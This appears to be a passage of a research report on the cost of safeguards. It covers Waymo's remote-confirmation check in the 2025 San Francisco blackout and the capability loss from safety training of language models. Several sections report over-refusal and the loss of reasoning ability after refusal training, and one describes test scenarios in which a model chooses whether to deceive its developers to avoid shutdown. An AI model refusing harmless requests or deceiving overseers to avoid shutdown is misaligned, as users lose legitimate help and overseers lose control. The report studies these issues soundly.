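| PLUTO with rules | 95.6 | 75.1 | 78.7 |
| CAFE-AD, network only | 88.6 | 71.6 | 88.6 |
| CAFE-AD with rules | 96.0 | 77.5 | 83.8 |

Without the rules, the new training raised PLUTO's progress by almost 7 points and slightly reduced its collisions. PLUTO's hesitation had therefore not made it safer, and removing the hesitation involved no tradeoff between safety and capability. For PlanTF, the same method raised progress by 5 points but worsened the collision score by almost 2.

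Contrary to expectation, the rules raised PLUTO's collision score by 8 points and its progress score by 10. The main loss was 7 points of comfort. The rules may have made the car move when the network would have kept it still. Any hesitation that remains with the rules switched off is not caused by them.

### When another driver creates the danger

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared Diffusion Planner with SSDS-DP, their own version of it, in 25 ordinary scenes. They then added a car that either cut in front of the planner's car and then braked, or braked and then cut in.

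| 25 scenes | Diffusion Planner, ordinary → dangerous | SSDS-DP, ordinary → dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score | 80.5 → 67.3 | 84.7 → 54.0 |
| Kept a safe time gap (percent) | 91 → 87 | 96 → 70 |
| Caused a collision (percent) | 4 → 23 | 4 → 26 |
| Comfort (percent) | 70 → 61 | 83 → 78 |

SSDS-DP did better than Diffusion Planner in ordinary traffic but lost 31 points in the dangerous scenes, while Diffusion Planner lost 13. Neither tried to steer around the other car. Diffusion Planner braked earlier and harder, which may explain both its lower comfort in ordinary traffic and its safer gaps in the dangerous scenes. If so, caution hurt performance in ordinary conditions and helped under shift, contrary to the hypothesis.

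The experiment compares two planners without removing anything from either, so it does not measure how much a safeguard reduces capability. SSDS-DP's lead in ordinary traffic is also doubtful, since the two planners score almost the same on all of Val14 (83.1 and 82.8). Their collision rates in the dangerous scenes differ by less than one scene in 25.

### Warning a driving policy of danger

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, compared driving policies with and without a safety measure, a predictor that estimates how soon the car will next crash or leave the road and passes this estimate to the policy. They trained the policies with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lag from the diabetes study, on driving data from either Waymo or nuPlan. They tested each policy in familiar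 conditions, using new scenes from its own dataset, and in unfamiliar ones, using scenes from the other dataset.

The table gives the predictor's effect on the success rate, in percentage points, and on the average penalty for crashing or leaving the road. A negative change in the penalty means safer driving. In each cell, the first figure is for the familiar dataset and the second for the unfamiliar one.

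| Algorithm | Success, trained on Waymo | Penalty, trained on Waymo | Success, trained on nuPlan | Penalty, trained on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −6 → +4 | −0.48 → −1.27 | −1 → −4 | −1.93 → +0.51 |
| PPO-Lag | +9 → −16 | −0.49 → −1.24 | −6 → −15 | −0.42 → −2.04 |
| TRPO-PID | +25 → +9 | +0.07 → −6.45 | +19 → +27 | +2.68 → +2.48 |
| OnCRPO | +1 → +2 | −1.01 → +2.06 | −18 → −19 | +1.96 → −3.80 |
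| P3O | +4 → −19 | −0.71 → −1.44 | +7 → +18 | −0.49 → +0.46 |

PPO-Lag trained on Waymo data fits the hypothesis. The predictor improved both success and safety on familiar scenes, but it lowered success by 16 points on nuPlan. When the training data came from nuPlan, the loss of success again grew under shift, from 6 points to 15. But the safety gain grew faster, so the success lost per unit of penalty avoided fell from about 14 points to about 7.

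The other algorithms show no consistent pattern. Under shift, the predictor's effect on success was worse in six of the ten comparisons, and its effect on safety was better in seven. All five algorithms limit the penalty during training, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not test one without a limit, so the results measure the effect of the predictor and not of the limit.

They also added random noise to the distance sensors of policies trained on Waymo data. Even fairly low noise raised CPO's average penalty from about 2 to more than 10, but with the predictor the penalty stayed below 3. The predictor therefore improved safety much more with noisy sensors than with clean ones.

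## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, to stop in the road. Some of them blocked an ambulance and firefighters. The taxis' safeguard was to call for human help, which normally delayed a car by only a few seconds.

### Asking a person before crossing

When a Waymo car reaches a dark traffic light, it treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where all cars stop and take turns to go. Sometimes it also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the blackout.

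The remote worker doesn't drive the car. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the worker sends information or advice, and the car's software decides whether to use it. An answer takes a few seconds on average. The software sometimes requests help even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

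Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request remote help, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did publish its staffing in *Advice, not control* (2026), which gives about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That staffing is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

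### The record in normal service

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
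| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

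These figures don't measure how much the confirmation check contributes to safety, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with the same cars without the check. They also count only crashes, so a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't affect them.

### The events of 20 December

The blackout began with a fire at an electrical substation. The utility, PG&E, said the main outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). That was nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company reported no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first few hours.

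*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the same regulator, includes city records of problems early in the blackout. The first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move the car so that other units could get in. From about 3 pm, emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline.

Waymo reported that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm. Answers came late, and some cars waited at dark junctions. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 came upon a stalled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters were sent to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher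 was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day. The city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

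Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, at least three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

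San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a committee hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. In its summary of the findings, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services and that people had retrieved cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to answer faster.

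SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports. But SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of stalled cars from that of the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway.

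### How a short wait becomes a long one

A simple queue shows how a check that takes seconds on most days can take many minutes on a bad one. The numbers here are only illustrative, since Waymo has not released the real ones. Suppose the remote staff can answer 150 requests an hour, or one every 24 seconds. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, the standard formula is

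average time from request to answer = 1 / (capacity − requests per hour)

with the result in hours. Multiplying it by the number of requests per hour gives the average number of cars waiting at any moment.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 minutes | 2 |
| 140 | 6 minutes | 14 |
| 149 | 1 hour | 149 |
| More than 150 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

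When requests rise 40 percent, from 100 an hour to 140, each car waits five times as long and seven times as many cars are waiting. At 200 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 50 cars every hour. After one hour, a car that requests help waits about 20 minutes.

When cars queue for help, each request lengthens the wait for the others, so the damage per request rises with the number of requests. In the first section's examples, by contrast, a safeguard that acted more often did no more damage each time. Even if a dark junction were no harder for a car than one it had crossed on an ordinary day, getting an answer about it would take much longer. Neither testing one car at a time nor a small power cut would reveal this problem, and Waymo says the checks had worked well in smaller outages.

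A backlog also lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If staff can handle 150 requests an hour, an hour with 200 requests leaves 50 cars waiting. If requests then fall to 100 an hour, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service, though many cars were also still on their way to depots.

The queue doesn't explain everything. The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. They had already struggled to get an effective response during an emergency in June 2025, so Waymo had some warning of that problem.

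### Three explanations

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In the queue example, this would mean taking cars off the road before requests exceeded 150 an hour. Waymo did begin sending some cars back to the depot at about 3 pm, but it did so because its own buildings had lost power. It kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began.

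Waymo also attributes the delays to a backlog, but puts more emphasis on the size of the blackout. It has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This relaxes the safeguard in the conditions where it had caused the most delay, much as the crowd robot's personal-space penalty in the previous section weakened as the crowd got denser. The change should help in the next power cut, but may not if something else makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

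Before Waymo explained what had happened, Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, as other experts also suspected, they might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account fits the last possibility best.

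Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request first doesn't help, because the car still can't move until the one ahead of it does. A system that treats each car as independent may therefore answer requests in a bad order, and delays can be longer than the queue formula predicts.

He also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help should count as fully able to handle its own difficulties. One alternative is a time limit on waiting. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Waymo's cars have a similar fallback for a lost connection. But Waymo attributes the problem in the blackout to slow answers, and says in its filing that cars wait until an agent deals with their request. A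 time limit might have cleared some of the lanes, although pulling over is difficult at a jammed junction.

### What would the cars have done without the check?

The four-cell comparison for the confirmation check is half empty:

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | answers within seconds | some cars wait for minutes |
| Without the check | not measured | not measured |

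Without the check, the cars would presumably have treated each dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed when their turn came. Many would probably have crossed safely, since the cars usually resolve their queries themselves before a worker replies. Waymo's decision to let them send fewer queries suggests that the company now agrees.

To measure the safety gain, researchers would need to know how often a worker told a car not to go, and how often going would have been dangerous. Waymo has not even released the number of requests, as the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complained to the regulator. The alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, also passed on second-hand reports that some cars drove through dark junctions without stopping. If those reports are right, the check did not prevent every mistake. Remote workers can also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that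 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

The check may also have been useful in the blackout. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could have driven off against an officer's signal. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two faults, one of which was that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A remote worker looking through the car's cameras might have caught such a mistake.

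The confirmation check reduced the cars' capability more in the blackout than on an ordinary day, because they waited longer. It is uncertain whether they lost more capability for each accident prevented, because the check may also have prevented more accidents than usual. The waiting wasted time and also did harm. A car that waits for confirmation protects its passengers and the people at the junction, but it puts a patient waiting for an ambulance at risk. If the check prevented few crashes that evening, it may have made the city less safe overall.

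The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 percent more than average, so a blocked street was more likely to delay help for someone in danger. A crash would also have been worse than usual, because it would have occupied emergency crews who were already busy.

### The response of regulators

At a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count of long stops three weeks later. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, covers topics such as permits, exemptions and airports, and does not rule on the blackout.

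SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, would give companies at most 5 minutes to move a driverless car that is blocking a road, or 30 minutes if the car needs towing or a field crew. In the queue example, the average wait is 5 minutes at 138 requests an hour, but about 37 percent of cars would wait longer than 5 minutes. For 99 percent of cars to get an answer within 5 minutes, requests could not exceed about 95 an hour, so the company would have to leave more than a third of its capacity unused on a normal day.

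### When moving is the mistake

Keeping traffic moving can be dangerous too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact; otherwise the car would have stayed where it was.

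Pulling over after a minor collision protects people by clearing the lane, but it caused serious injury when a Cruise car did it with a person underneath. The Cruise car should have stayed still until someone had checked the scene, whereas many of the Waymo cars in the blackout should probably have moved without a check. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it.

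Waymo's cars have also driven too boldly in unusual conditions. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from driving on freeways without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". Making the cars more decisive at dark traffic lights would not have prevented these incidents, and doing so everywhere could have caused more.

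## What safety training costs language models on reasoning benchmarks

Waymo's confirmation check normally delayed a car by a few seconds, but nobody outside the company could compare the cars with and without it. Language models are easier to study because researchers can give a model the same tests before and after safety training. The results are evidence about the first of the hypothesis's four claims, that a safeguard reduces performance only slightly in ordinary conditions. In some experiments safety training barely reduced performance, but in others the model lost most of its ability to do maths.

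### Early measurements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the web, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly.

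After this training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a sentence-completion test and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process made the drop smaller on every test and raised the sentence-completion score above GPT-3's. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep these drops small because developers may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse.

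InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety, though, because OpenAI trained it to be helpful and not to refuse. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when users asked for biased answers, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

Anthropic trained language models to be both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved on tests without worked examples and stayed level on tests with a few. One reading is that the training mainly taught large models to recognize what a question required, which the examples would have shown them anyway. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could mislead researchers.

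*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made some large models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they found was model merging, such as averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF.

### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay from about September 2024, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF. All the leading companies use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because people find the resulting models far more useful. GPT-4 is both safer and more useful than its raw version.

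One commenter objected that this credits safety with the benefits of helpfulness. The commenter expected the model to become even more capable if the people ranking answers judged only helpfulness, not harm. The essay's reply was that RLHF changes much more than whether a model refuses.

Both sides could be right, because gains from helpfulness training can hide a loss from teaching refusal (see the first section). A company deciding whether to release a raw model or a trained one needs to know the combined effect of both kinds of training. The right baseline for measuring the effect of safety training alone is a model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues trained such models, which were much easier to provoke into harmful answers, but their main benchmark comparison was with raw models.

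Another commenter pointed out that even if alignment work improves AI on average, building a safe and very powerful system could still be harder than building a dangerous one. If safety training improved scores on today's benchmarks, that would not rule out this possibility.

### A large loss in reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three such models that were already good at reasoning and trained them to refuse harmful requests. All three have 32 billion parameters and come from Qwen-32B-Instruct, which provides a clean baseline for measuring the effects of the safety training.

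The safety training used two datasets, SafeChain and DirectRefusal, each with 1,000 examples, and made five passes through each. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about a harmful question before the refusal. In DirectRefusal, the entire chain of thought before the refusal is "I should not answer this question!"

The benchmarks were AIME24 (competition maths), GPQA (science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (a broader set of maths problems). To measure harm, Huang and colleagues asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

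| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain (11 percent of the original score) and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal (49 percent). The model with DirectRefusal scored lower than Qwen had before reasoning training. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there amounts to three problems, but its scores on the other tests also fell.

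Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. SafeChain reversed about two thirds of that increase.

### Two points on a curve

The two datasets improved safety by different amounts, so neither 7 nor 31 points is the model's single safety tax. SafeChain reduced harmful answers by 29.6 points and accuracy by 7.09 points, a loss of 0.24 points of accuracy per point of safety gained. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by 59.6 points, with a loss of 0.52 points of accuracy per point of safety. Moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal adds 30 points of safety and loses another 23.8 points of accuracy, or 0.79 per point. That is more than three times the rate for SafeChain, which is the kind of bend one would expect from Young's curve.

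The other two models show why two points are not enough to draw the curve. On GPQA, the one reasoning benchmark that Huang and colleagues report for all three, the results were:

| Points of accuracy lost / points of harmful answers prevented | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 7.1 / 29.6 | 23.2 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.0 / 8.6 | 15.2 / 44.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 8.1 / −1.0 | 14.6 / 28.3 |

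After safety training with SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Because this result is worse on both measures, it can't lie on the curve of best achievable tradeoffs, so at least some of these losses come from poor methods rather than from a conflict between safety and reasoning.

To plot the tradeoff between safety and reasoning as a curve, researchers need a single method whose strength they can adjust. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) provides one, though its reward covers helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 2.3 points. The paper describes the losses as slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen on GSM8K.

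### The loss depends on the exam

Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 2 points in that experiment, compared with 17 on the maths problems. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found a larger gap after ordinary safety fine-tuning of a similar Qwen model. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 67.8 percent, while its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 91.0 to 24.2 percent. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the large drop in maths.

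The test formats may explain part of this. For MMLU, the model only had to pick an option with its next word, whereas GSM8K required a written solution. A model that has learned to answer briefly or refuse can lose many points on written solutions without losing any on a forced choice.

Cai and colleagues also measured the exchange rate directly and looked for ways to lower it. They worked with *attention heads*, the many small units in a language model that relate words to one another. They scored each head on how strongly the updates for safety and for general ability pulled it in opposite directions, and on how much the model's general ability depended on it. Then they fine-tuned only some of the heads:

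| Llama-3.1-8B | General ability (percent) | Safety (percent) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 66.1 | 67.2 | |
| All heads | 36.8 | 90.6 | 1.25 |
| A random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 0.30 |
| The quarter with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 0.41 |
| The quarter with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit came from changing fewer heads, and choosing them well added about 3.5 points. The choice mattered more for Qwen, which scored 73.3 with the low-conflict quarter of heads and 54.8 with the high-conflict quarter.

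### Safety examples in the model's own words

SafeChain cost the DeepSeek model only 1 point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea with a method called DGR:

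1. Ask the model that is about to receive safety training to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words.
2. Discard restatements that ramble past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comment on the instructions, and use the original text in their place.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

They tried it on three safety datasets with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above. The reasoning score is the average score on four benchmarks, and the safety score is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests.

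| Original → rewritten examples (percent) | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| *No safety training* | *57.8* | *38.3* |

Rewriting cut DirectRefusal's exchange rate from 0.64 to 0.16, so most of the original loss was unnecessary for the safety gained. The same was true of some of the CLIP defences. The remaining losses, between 9 and 16 points, are still large.

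Rewriting also reduced safety somewhat where it was hardest to achieve. On WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests, the share of safe answers with DirectRefusal fell from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 91.6 to 82.0 percent, while the share for plain harmful requests hardly changed.

In one run, safety training did not lower the reasoning score. Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples and left the model's own weights unchanged. Safety reached 98.7 percent and reasoning 59.2, the latter slightly above the untrained model's score. The matching run with the original examples is not a useful comparison because its safety scores are identical to the untrained model's, which suggests the training had no effect.

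Next they varied the amount of unfamiliar text. With original DirectRefusal examples, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. When they kept the number at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. (The two experiments should agree at 600 original examples, but one has 16.4 percent there and the other 29.0, so single runs may vary a lot.)

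Most of the safety gain comes from very few examples. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety average from 38.3 to 89.3 percent, and a thousand raised it to 99.5 percent. Nearly all the damage to reasoning between 100 and 600 examples therefore accompanied the last 10 points of safety improvement.

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning suffers in proportion to "distribution shift", which they measured by comparing the model's answers to maths problems before and after safety training. That measure is partly circular, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will also write different answers. They note that the trained models kept repeating stock safety phrases, so some of the lost points may come from refusals rather than faulty reasoning. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changed the training data directly, though it probably also replaced one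 fixed sentence with longer and more varied thoughts.

The distribution shift in this work is between the safety examples and the model's own way of writing, not between the benchmarks and the conditions in which people later use the model. All the benchmarks were standard, so the results explain why safety training can greatly reduce reasoning performance in ordinary conditions, but they don't show whether the loss is larger under other conditions.

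How researchers run the benchmarks also affects the scores. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B with nearly the same recipe as Huang and colleagues. Both teams' models scored 35.4 percent on GPQA, but their MATH500 scores were 74.4 and 48.8 percent. Differences in how the teams graded written maths answers could explain some of that gap.

### Training on safety and reasoning together

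In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning instead of giving the model examples to copy. A grading model scores each response to a harmful request on four things: whether the chain of thought assesses the danger, whether the chain of thought and the answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful besides a refusal. The training also includes maths, coding and general questions.

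At each step, the algorithm computes one update that would improve safety, g_s, and one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product g_s·g_r is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

new g_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose the reasoning update is (0, 1) and the safety update is (3, −1). Their inner product is −1, so the safety update becomes (3, 0). It still moves the model 3 units towards safety and no longer opposes the reasoning update.

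| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, before → after (percent) | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

These averages show almost no loss in reasoning performance. Five rival methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by between 2 and 6 points and left it less safe than this method did. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

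The averages make the method look slightly better than it is. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but its average fell by less than 1 point because the other four scores stayed level or rose slightly. It had also received extra reasoning training that the baseline had not, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing a raw model with one trained to be helpful and harmless. Removing the projection step lowered the MATH500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by about 1, so the step helps modestly.

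The mathematical guarantee applies to small steps and to the kinds of reasoning in the training mix. It does not cover skills left out of the mix, and the benchmarks would not reveal their loss because they tested the same subjects as the mix (maths, code and general knowledge). The benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5 to 22 percent, even with training to prevent them.

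### Safety from the start

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems that behave well under pressure. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to deceive its developers to avoid a shutdown.

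Training on the synthetic text cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. On questions from sources that the text had not covered, the share fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the safety gain held under a mild shift in topic. All the models then received the same further training in helpfulness and safety, along with a prompt to behave well. After that, the share was 34 percent without the synthetic text and 9 percent with it.

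The unprotected baseline in this experiment is an unusually good comparison because the other model differs from it mainly in that 1 percent of text. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49 percent for the baseline and 45 percent for the model trained with synthetic text throughout. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but the change varied widely between benchmarks. Instruction-following did not change, while accuracy on a basic science test fell from 85 to 74 percent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense with two options per question, accuracy fell from 66 to 55 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

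Adding the text only in the last 1 percent of training gave a better tradeoff. Benchmark scores fell by 2 points instead of 4, and the fully trained model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time instead of 13.2 percent. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The first claim of the hypothesis therefore holds for only some safety methods. A careful developer can keep the average loss to a few points on standard exams, but a careless choice of 1,000 training examples can halve a model's score. The larger loss is easy to see on a maths benchmark, so it is not the hidden loss described in the hypothesis.

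### Predicting the tax from geometry

Young's theory, the source of the curve in the first section, also offers a way to estimate the tax before any safety training, from the directions that stand for safety and for each capability in a model's activations. Young defines the tax rate as

τ = ‖P_C v*‖²

Here v* is the unit vector in the safety direction, and P_C v* is its projection onto the span of the capability directions. With a single capability direction at angle α to the safety direction, τ is cos²α, which is zero when the two are at right angles.

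The main result is that the best available bargains lie on an ellipse whose shape depends only on the angle. Holding capability fixed gives the amount of safety available at no cost:

free safety = B√(1 − τ)

where B is how far training may move the activations. Take B = 1 and an angle of 120 degrees. Since cos 120° is −0.5, τ is 0.25 and the free safety is √0.75, or 0.87. Moving straight along the safety direction gives a full 1 unit of safety but lowers capability by 0.5. The first 0.87 units of safety are free, and the last 0.13 cost almost 4 units of capability each. The projection step in SAVeR² does much the same thing, by giving up a little safety to avoid moving against reasoning.

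The tax rate τ doesn't show whether moving towards safety raises or lowers capability. At 60 degrees τ is also 0.25, but moving straight towards safety raises capability by 0.5, which is a negative tax. Young describes small angles as the hardest case, but by the formula safety and capability rise together at those angles. Capability falls at angles above 90 degrees, so a developer needs to know the angle, not just τ.

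The theory also predicts how the tax changes with a model's size. Roughly,

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

where d is the number of dimensions in the activations and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model is short of room. A hundred such capabilities in 4,096 dimensions add about 0.02, and larger models have more room. The other part, τ₀, remains at any size because the skills really are related. Young expects this for persuasive writing and chemistry, but not for arithmetic or translation.

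The results of Xie and colleagues are in the predicted direction. On the three exams used at both sizes, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 47 points after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 26. Two sizes are too few to test the formula, and losses this large may fall outside the theory, which assumes that training changes the activations only slightly.

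The theory also assumes that straight directions represent safety and capability well, and that the right safety direction is already known. Young shows that several earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too.

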